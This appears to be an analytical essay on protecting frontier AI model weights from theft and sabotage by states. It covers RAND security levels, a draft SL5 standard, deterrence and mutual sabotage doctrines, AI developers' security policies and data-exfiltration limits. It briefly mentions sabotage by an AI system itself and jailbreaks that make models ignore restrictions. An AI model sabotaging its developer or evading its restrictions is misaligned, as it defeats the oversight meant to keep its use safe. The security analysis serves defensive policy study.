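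Staff vetting is meant to catch spies and people whom a state could bribe or threaten. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the upper two levels the company also interviews the candidate and their references. People at the highest level repeat the checks every 13 months. Only they may enter a secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there together. A state would then have to recruit two people or deceive one of them, whereas Linwei Ding needed nobody's help to copy Google's files.

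These parts address most of the eight attack vectors that RAND judged likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Two encryption devices help against deliberate backdoors, shielding helps against side-channel attacks, and vetting helps against planted job candidates. A network with no public interface prevents outsiders from extracting the model through its answers. The draft covers force and influence less fully. It includes alarms but has no control covering armed guards, which are part of RAND's SL5 benchmark, and nothing on a state pressuring the company through its investors, which RAND addressed at SL4. Later versions may fill those gaps, though no private company could be expected to stop a military takeover.

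### What the authors concede

Thiergart and colleagues say that some of their requirements approximate government capabilities that private companies may not be able to match. Vetting is the clearest case, because a company can ask candidates about their lives and search lawful private sources but lacks a government's records and legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that such vetting is enough against a state that spends years preparing an agent, and they suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws as possible remedies. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

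Government methods would not solve everything either. In her talk, Thiergart said that US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The standard allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network if they meet the same building rules. That makes the plan easier for staff to accept, but it adds buildings to guard and cables to protect. According to the standard, it is uncertain whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

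Certification is another weak point. Under the standard, the company's own security chief or site manager approves the building. The authors ask whether that gives any real assurance compared with government approval. A manager under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to be lenient.

The draft standard also acknowledges that parts of its design depart sharply from current practice. The ban on interactive coding beside the weights, for example, would slow researchers' work every day. Other parts depend on technology that does not yet exist. Nobody can reliably detect poisoned data prepared by a sophisticated attacker, and the draft says that fully dealing with this threat will take research breakthroughs. Suitable chips may not arrive in time. The draft also leaves each organisation to set its own speed limit on enclaves. RAND's view that SL5 is mostly an engineering problem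 therefore holds better for theft of the weights than for the wider set of attacks that the standard tries to cover.

### The missing test

Nobody has shown that a system like this can survive an OC5 operation. Some of RAND's experts thought that none ever would, and past breaches give them some support. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches, despite their strict rules for staff and buildings, including the building rules that the standard borrows. The leaks included hacking tools, which take up far less space than a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data might protect weights better than it could have protected those tools.

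Direct proof would be almost impossible. To be 95 percent confident that a system stops more than half of all top-priority operations, testers would have to see it stop five independent ones in a row, because a system that stopped exactly half would stop all five about 3 percent of the time. Even one realistic OC5 operation could take years. No defence at this level could therefore meet the objection's standard of evidence, and a claim to have reached SL5 will always depend partly on judgement.

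Smaller tests could still show that a design fails. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes staff who try to get data out of the secure area and software that keeps trying to contact the internet from inside it. Thiergart has proposed that US intelligence agencies test the defences, and MATS, a research training programme, says her team is working with AI developers to build mock SL5 data centres. Attacks on those mock-ups would reveal design mistakes before construction begins, though a mock-up cannot reproduce years of bribery or a chip altered at the factory.

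The standard does not answer the objection directly. It claims only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations, and it lists open questions alongside the design. In her talk, Thiergart said she thought developers could still succeed if they tried very hard, and she was more certain that they could make attacks much more expensive. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, says the task force aims to increase the probability that developers have protection by 2028.

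On this more modest reading, the case succeeds if SL5 would reduce the chance of theft or sabotage by enough to justify its price, even without proof that SL5 would hold. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how large that reduction would be, and a developer would have to order the buildings and chips years before it could find out.

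## The case that defence will not hold and must be backed by deterrence

Sceptics expect that those buildings and chips would fail against a determined state. A state with years to spend, recruits inside the company and a stock of unknown flaws needs to succeed only once. The defender also can't keep the weights in locked storage, because they have to be loaded onto machines whenever anyone trains or runs the model.

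If the sceptics are right, developers need more than better protection. One option is deterrence, which its supporters propose in two forms. In the first, a government warns that it will punish anyone who steals from or sabotages its AI companies. In the second, rival governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Two years against a top-priority effort

In an online debate about security for automated AI research, a supporter of SL5 defined state-proof protection as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. A sceptic with a background in formal security work replied that the only way to achieve this was never to create the model.

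The supporter's target is demanding. If the risk is the same every month, an 80 percent chance of going two years without a theft requires keeping the monthly chance of theft below about 0.9 percent, and a 90 percent chance requires keeping it below about 0.4 percent. At those limits, the chance of going five years without a theft would be only 57 percent and 77 percent, respectively.

The supporter and the sceptic were partly talking about different attackers. The supporter meant one of China's three most important cyber operations of the year, which is roughly RAND's OC5. The sceptic at first thought this meant one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, ahead of taking Taiwan or preventing unrest over the economy. Almost nobody claims that a company could withstand that, and the supporter accepted that developers might soon need protection beyond SL5. Clearing this up narrowed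 their disagreement about SL5 but did not end it. The sceptic still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in constant use to stay safe from an OC5 operation for two years.

The sceptic also thought that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, and that developers would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that ask for very high security often refuse the only measures that would provide it, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The second objection is about whether developers will build SL5, not whether it would work. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown some interest in the draft SL5 standard, but they have not yet had to pay to implement it.

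Both sides were giving personal judgements. The sceptic preferred preparing for the consequences of a theft and did not recommend deterrence, but doubted that developers would prepare, because they would first have to admit that their protection would probably fail.

### How a threat changes the attacker's decision

A state gains from an attempted theft, on average, only if

*pV* > *c* + *aR*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the weights are worth to the state, *c* is the cost of one more operation, *a* is the chance that the victim's government identifies the state and responds, and *R* is the harm that the response does. Better protection lowers *p* and raises *c*, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment works through *a* and *R*.

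Even a defence that sometimes fails makes a threat more effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the weights are worth $20 billion to a state, and an operation to steal them costs $1 billion and has a 20 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $4 billion, or $3 billion after the cost of the operation. If the state expects a response one time in four, that response has to cost it more than $12 billion to deter the attempt. If better protection halves the chance of success, the response only has to cost it more than $4 billion.

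### A declared policy of punishment

Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important item on its agenda. The strategy would consist of a detailed, largely classified document to guide American officials in choosing a response, and a short public statement to warn foreign governments without revealing exactly what the United States would do.

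Officials would scale their responses to the offence. They would treat the theft of weights, sabotage of a data centre, an attack through a supplier and coercion of a company's staff differently, and match them with measures such as sanctions or diplomatic penalties. The public statement would leave out the details, because a published list of penalties would limit officials' choices and help a state work out which attacks were worth the punishment.

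A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made it official US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. But *AI Security Priorities* reports that, as of early 2026, the government had not said how it would respond to an attack on a private AI company, and no office was responsible for extending existing deterrence policies to AI. A foreign state might therefore think that stealing model weights carried little risk. If the United States retaliated anyway, it would face the dangers of a confrontation without having prevented the theft.

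Attribution is a problem for any such policy. The US government usually works out who carried out a major cyber operation, but often cannot prove this in public without giving away its sources. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to act on evidence they cannot publish. If they wait for proof that outsiders accept, *a* will be low and the threat weak, but if they act without it, allies may see the punishment as arbitrary and the accused state will deny the accusation, as China did after CrowdStrike's report.

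A warning might also reveal a weakness, because a government that calls certain AI systems strategic assets tells its rivals that these systems are valuable and that it is worried about them. The danger from a general statement seems small, since US intelligence had already reported in 2024 that foreign services treated AI as a priority target. Naming particular sites would be riskier.

### Spying is harder to deter than destruction

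Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The absence of such an attack is some evidence that a vague threat can prevent destruction. But, like the absence of known weight thefts, it could also mean that no state has yet had a good enough reason to attack.

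Threats have had less visible success against spying. Russian and Chinese groups broke into Microsoft years after the SolarWinds and RSA operations, even though the head of the NSA had publicly blamed China for the RSA theft. Public blame was not enough to prevent these break-ins. Threats may still have deterred other operations, since nobody outside a government hears of the ones it decides against.

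A declared policy of deterrence would probably do more to protect data centres from destruction than to protect weights from theft. A power cut is obvious at once, but a victim may never notice that a file has been copied. A threat of war over copied files is also hard to believe, and governments expect one another to spy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. That might change if governments came to regard stealing a leading model as worse than ordinary spying.

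### Mutual sabotage

The second form of deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. It is meant to stop any country from using superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, to dominate the others. It would work in five steps:

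1. A country gets close to superintelligence, most likely by having AI systems take over AI research completely, so that each generation designs the next.
2. Its rivals decide that they are in danger whatever happens. If the project succeeds, its owner might develop weapons that overcome even a nuclear arsenal. If the owner loses control of the AI, everyone is threatened.
3. The rivals use spies, or inspections if they can get them, to follow the project's progress.
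4. They start to sabotage it. They begin with covert disruption of training and, if the project continues, move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and eventually wider hostilities.
5. Because the first country foresees all this, it slows down or negotiates instead.

Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country threatens to strike a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

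The fourth step depends on AI projects being easy to disable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this would fall behind its competitors.

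This claim differs from the sceptics' claim about theft, and either could be true without the other. A thief has to get terabytes of data out of a guarded building, ideally unnoticed, whereas a saboteur may only have to cut off the electricity. SL5's limits on outgoing data don't protect the building from a missile.

### How much sabotage could achieve

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes what China might do to an American project, from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions. The table lists five of these options and their main limits. Several of the limits come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and from *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND political scientist Mazarr.

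| Action | Intended effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a training run | Interrupts or spoils the training | Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy |
| Cyberattack that destroys hardware | Puts machines out of use | Sites use different equipment, and operators can switch off the power |
| Covert sabotage by hired criminals | Cuts cables or grid connections, or blows up a data centre | Affects few sites at a time, and investigators may trace it |
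| Missile strikes | Destroy data centres and power supplies | Hundreds of possible targets, and a serious risk of war |
| Nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere | Damages electronics across the country and sets AI back by years | Cripples the whole economy and invites nuclear retaliation |

The milder actions probably delay a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet likely affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If a developer notices spoiled training after two weeks and returns to a clean copy, it loses about two weeks plus the time needed to find the fault. An attacker would need about 13 such successes to cause six months of delay, and the developer would be more alert after each one. Hidden damage to the finished model might do more harm, because its owner could no longer trust it. *Refining MAIM* reports that in the war games on superintelligence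 its author has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged and slowed each other but neither ever stopped, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

Delay may not be enough to change a government's mind. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected in an earlier essay that a country which stops its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Let *V* be the value of finishing, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *L* the extra loss from being sabotaged instead of stopping voluntarily. On average, carrying on is the better choice when (1 − *s*)*V* > *sL*. If *L* is a tenth of *V*, sabotage has to succeed at least 91 percent of the time to deter the project. If *L* is as large as *V*, 50 percent is enough.

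So the threat works only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or if the attacker also does a great deal of other damage. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion, and warns that threats against targets unrelated to AI would be far more dangerous. A cautious government might give up at lower odds of successful sabotage than the algebra suggests, while one that feared for its survival might continue even at higher odds.

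Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most severely, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones. A country that continues anyway has to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but in making it they give up much of the original promise that no country would dare to start one.

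### Red lines that a rival can see

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterrence over AI has none, because a country can move towards superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Hendrycks suggests treating a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as the trigger. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after its main training.

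Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. Laws often require people to behave "reasonably", and people adjust their behaviour without an exact definition. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

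These examples weaken the demand for precision, but they all involve acts that others can see, such as an aircraft appearing on radar. Rivals can't observe research on a company's private network in the same way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on this weakness, since a rival that misjudges a project may attack too early or too late. Inspections would help, but MIRI's essay points out that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular, because a state threatens sabotage to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

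Attribution matters less here than for a policy of punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible. That is true of the damage itself, but they also want early attacks to warn a country that it has crossed a line. A victim that doesn't know who sent the warning might blame the wrong country or take the sabotage for an accident.

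### The danger of escalation

A threat to attack data centres can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials expect China to think this way, they will treat its threats as bluffs.

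Mazarr fears that two countries watching each other for an ill-defined danger would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each would also have a reason to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might consider sabotage even without a doctrine. But if governments adopted MAIM openly, their officials would plan for such attacks and expect them from others, which could make a mistake more likely.

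How much this matters depends on whether superintelligence would arrive suddenly. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, so that no country gains an overwhelming advantage at any one moment. He also cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect such a moment. If he is right, governments will have little reason to sabotage anyone, and MAIM would create danger in order to address a problem they may never face.

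Delaney has tried to quantify the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's opinions, but they show how quickly moderate doubts compound. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent.

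### Deterrence and protection can conflict

A declared policy of punishment treats sabotage of a data centre as an offence, whereas MAIM relies on such sabotage to keep countries in check. The United States could hardly commit itself to severe retaliation for sabotage and also accept it as a normal part of a stable balance, so the two forms of deterrence can't be combined into one stronger policy.

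MAIM also conflicts with the plan for SL5. MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja would see signs of hostile intent if a rival refused transparency and hardened its projects. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not want developers to reach SL5, because weaker security lets rivals see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sees some promise in deterrence, similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

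Better protection against theft could encourage sabotage. A country that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to attack, because it can partly keep up if it has enough chips to run the model. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to. If SL5 removed that option, China might have to choose between falling behind and sabotage. Theft is still harmful, but a developer planning for SL5 should expect some attackers to switch to sabotage instead of giving up.

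Other critics of MAIM want to deter attacks by making them fail. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and strengthen its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient network of AI companies and infrastructure, so that an attacker would have less to gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) This is a calmer form of deterrence, but it again relies on protection. Having many data centres lets a company carry on after losing one, but each additional site that holds the weights is another place where a thief could steal them.

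## The case for raising attackers' costs now

A company can start making attacks more expensive fairly soon, whereas it would need years to obtain the buildings and chips for SL5 and cannot threaten retaliation on behalf of a government. On this view, developers should reach SL3, move towards SL4 and accept that a top-priority operation by a leading state might still succeed. Of the three views, this is the closest to what the leading developers do, though Anthropic presents its current protection as a step towards something stronger.

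### What partial protection can do

Most state operations are standard ones, and only a handful of targets face a top-priority effort. A developer at SL4 could therefore expect to stop most state attempts on an ordinary valuable target. SL3 is worth having even for a developer that worries mainly about governments, because a criminal who steals the weights can sell them to a government.

Better protection also makes each attempt riskier for a state, because a company that monitors its network closely is more likely to expose a zero-day that the state uses elsewhere.

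This argument is weaker for a leading AI developer, which may not be an ordinary valuable target. If a government comes to see a model as decisive for its military or economy, the developer becomes one of the handful of exceptional targets.

AI may also be letting weaker attackers do what only stronger ones could do before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. Anthropic based this conclusion on people who misused its own models, and they may not be typical of attackers in general. But if the conclusion is even partly right, a developer has to keep improving its security just to keep out the same attackers.

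Delaying theft is useful because models become outdated quickly. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a state that took two years to steal a model might find that better ones were already available for free. If the chance of theft is the same every month, a developer that keeps it to 10 percent has a 28 percent chance of protecting a model for a year. At 5 percent a month the chance is 54 percent, and at 2 percent it is 78 percent.

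Delaying theft works only if the attacker has to start again for each model. An intruder who stays hidden in the network can copy new models as they appear, so the developer also has to find and remove intruders. Delay would help less if a stolen model could automate AI research, because the thief could then use it to catch up.

### What isolation costs

The main reason not to go straight to SL5 is that isolation slows research while rivals carry on. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that better protection would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She says in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* that this would slow work on improving models and have a real economic cost.

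Isolation can slow research so much that a developer loses more of its lead than it protects. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer is *L* months ahead of its rivals, and isolation slows its research by a fraction *f* for *T* months. It loses about *fT* months of its lead. If isolation also lowers the chance of a theft over that period from *q* to *r*, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation saves (*q* − *r*)*L* months on average. With a six-month lead, a two-year period and a fall in the chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent, isolation saves 2.4 months, so it protects the lead only if it slows research by less than 10 percent.

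These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts only the developer's lead. A government would also care about what a thief could do with the model, which might justify a much greater slowdown.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can isolate part of its work and stay competitive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. Employees could reach only the projects they were cleared for. According to Babel's *FT*, people working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared space, and some rooms opened only to approved fingerprints.

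OpenAI has continued to release leading models since then, though outsiders can't tell how much these rules slowed its work. The rules didn't cover everything, as the Axios attack of March 2026 showed.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times's unnamed sources had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Rosen went further on the record, telling the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what a company needs against a country such as China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). The rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack, and Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

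A single rating also hides differences between areas of a company's security. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company might meet most of the SL4 rules on access to weights and still miss SL3 because of how it handles outside software.

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the report's appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic designed its present measures to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. Anthropic added that no leading developer can currently stop those attackers.

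The part about Anthropic is fairly strong evidence, since the company had little to gain by admitting a weakness. The part about its competitors is weaker because Anthropic can't inspect their security.

The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on the rate at which data can leave
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- physical security keys for logging in
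- checks on which devices may connect
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of networks from one another
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations

Each control puts another obstacle in an attacker's way. For example, a spy who hijacks a powerful cloud account has at most an hour before the system requires another login. But Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work as a whole.

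Anthropic also expects defending against these attackers to become harder. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as the company makes it harder to copy a model by querying it, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The same August report mentions Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which only invited outside organisations can use. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic leaves nation-states out of the attackers it plans for, even though a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. This is a serious problem for an approach based on delay, because a developer's best model may be one it never sells, and a thief who took it early would gain the developer's entire lead.

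### Whom Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic sets out its security aims in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but ASL-3 excludes the most dangerous ones, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

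The exclusion dates from May 2025. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic argued that ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger of many people using an unrestricted model to make weapons. It thought a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, was a likelier route to that than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The other danger that called for ASL-3 at the time was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

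This reasoning makes sense for the dangers it covers, but little of it applies to espionage, where a state may need to recruit only one employee.

In an online debate, someone at Anthropic gave a personal view that ASL-3 should stop cloud company employees from stealing the weights if they have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. A critic thought it unlikely that Anthropic could do so. This matters because such an employee could be the easiest person for a state to recruit.

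For more capable models, Anthropic separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four dangerous capabilities or uses, and the table shows the three for which it recommends protection against weight theft.

| What the AI can do | Attackers the industry should stop | Security the industry would need | Anthropic's own plan |
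|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones | Well-resourced teams | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Teams backed by leading states, and insiders with the fullest access | Roughly SL4 | Research into much stronger security, and central records of all critical development work |

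In the last row, Anthropic wants the industry to withstand teams backed by leading states, but SL4 is meant to stop only those states' standard operations. An AI that could automate research would be an obvious reason to launch a top-priority operation. Anthropic therefore seems to accept, even in its most ambitious recommendation, that the most determined attack could succeed. But it also says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, which leaves room to raise it.

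It makes an exception for developers who accept credible industry-wide safety rules, since they would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. A treaty between governments could in principle reduce the security developers need.

The European Union instead asks for security through a voluntary code of practice, which helps makers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that the code requires extensive cybersecurity measures, while the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse.

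### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which promises less. Version 2.2 called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what competitors did.

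Under the new approach, Anthropic calls the industry-wide security levels recommendations and says it can't commit to following them on its own. It would still delay development in some cases, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would also delay if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay development.

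The company also stopped listing the controls each future level would require, because it found such lists too rigid. Developers would instead argue that particular attackers could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. This approach lets developers adapt as attacks change, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls.

In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of goals, and it grades its own progress on those goals. One goal was to start what it calls "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. It had launched them by April 2026. The projects could lead to much better protection, but starting them doesn't yet make the weights safer.

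### Whether companies spend enough

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". An economic argument supports her. Suppose a theft would do $50 billion of harm, $5 billion of it to the developer. A $1 billion measure that lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer's share of that saving would be only $500 million. A company that considered only its own losses would not pay for the measure.

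Developers lose something valuable when a rival copies their work, and OpenAI sped up its efforts to tighten security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. But a state that kept a stolen model inside its intelligence agencies would take no customers from the developer. Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to defend against such states, which are the hardest thieves to stop.

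The theft of an AI company's discoveries could also harm people outside the company. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. According to World Journal, the agency is concerned that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, Daily Sabah reports. If it did materialise, banks, governments and ordinary users would bear most of the loss.

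Rosen wants the government to demand more of companies, but also to provide the classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise she says they need. Other experts blamed the weak protection on competition, the cost of security and too little government involvement.

A legal requirement would not on its own solve this. Gardhouse and colleagues found that regulating AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, takes technical expertise that governments struggle to provide. A government that can't tell SL3 from SL4 in practice would have trouble enforcing either level. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that standards could be weaker if companies help write them.

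Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needs continued cooperation between companies and governments. According to Newsit, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it also uses AI in its defences. In their replies, neither company disputed that a leading state might get through its defences.

Anthropic argues that one company can't fix the problem by pausing on its own to improve its protection, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against an open-ended pause, but it doesn't justify delaying measures that slow research only a little.

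*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and needs help from the national security community. But RAND was describing SL5, and the industry-wide recommendation is roughly SL4, so the quotation doesn't explain why Anthropic could not commit to the recommendation.

Anthropic does support some legal duties. In June, it proposed requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and, at least every six months, a risk report, though it conceded that transparency alone is not enough (Anthropic, 2026). Such reports would help the public see which developers are behind, but they would not fund the measure in the example above.

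### How to tell whether delay is useful

A rating on RAND's scale doesn't measure how many months a set of defences would delay an attacker. A developer could get a better idea by hiring a test team with the staff and budget of an OC4 operation, then timing how long the team took to reach the weights and how long the defenders took to notice. If an improvement to the defences increased the team's time from three months to 15, the extra year would be long enough for most models to lose their lead over free alternatives. An increase from one week to three would add almost no protection, even though the time had tripled.

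The test would be more convincing if outsiders ran it and published the times. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems. With that access, evaluators could repeat the test after each major change and see which measures were worth the disruption to research.

Real attackers can provide evidence too. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights in its systems as bait. An intruder who opens the fake file reveals that the other defences have failed, and the network records may show how long the intruder took to reach it. If intruders took longer to reach the bait after a security improvement, that would be good evidence that the improvement slowed them down. If nobody touched it, the developer would learn much less, since a skilled spy might have recognised the trap.

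Developers would also have to compare their results. If one company takes two years to break into and another with a nearly equal model takes a month, a state can attack the second and lose little time.

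## Whether model weights can be kept inside the data centre

All three views depend on how hard it is to get a model's weights out of the data centre. Supporters of SL5 count on the size of the file to slow a thief down, while sceptics expect a determined state to steal it anyway. A developer that only hopes to delay theft needs to know how many months its defences would delay it.

An attacker who breaks into the machines that run a model still has to move terabytes of data out before anyone intervenes. A developer can limit how fast data leaves, check that outgoing answers are genuine, keep the weights unreadable on the machines, or disconnect the machines from outside networks.

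### Limits on outgoing data

The time it takes to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave the data centre. Stealing a 2-terabyte model takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes about 6.3 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. But if the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes only about 145 days at the slower rate.

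| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 terabytes | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours | 6 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 benchmark) | 3.3 years | 2.5 months | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 145 days | 23 days |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (RAND's SL4 benchmark) | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |

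These times assume the thief can use the whole allowance. For a model of this size, RAND allows more data out at SL5 than at SL4, but at SL5 several people have to approve the data that leaves.

An output limit weakens gradually. If the thief compresses the weights to half their previous size, the transfer takes half as long, but the developer can restore the delay by halving the limit. The limit fails completely only if the thief gets around it, for example through a connection that nobody thought to restrict.

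RAND's safety margin of at least tenfold for compressed copies of the weights might not be enough if an attacker can compress them 16-fold. Compression of 100-fold would make most limits on outbound data far too loose.

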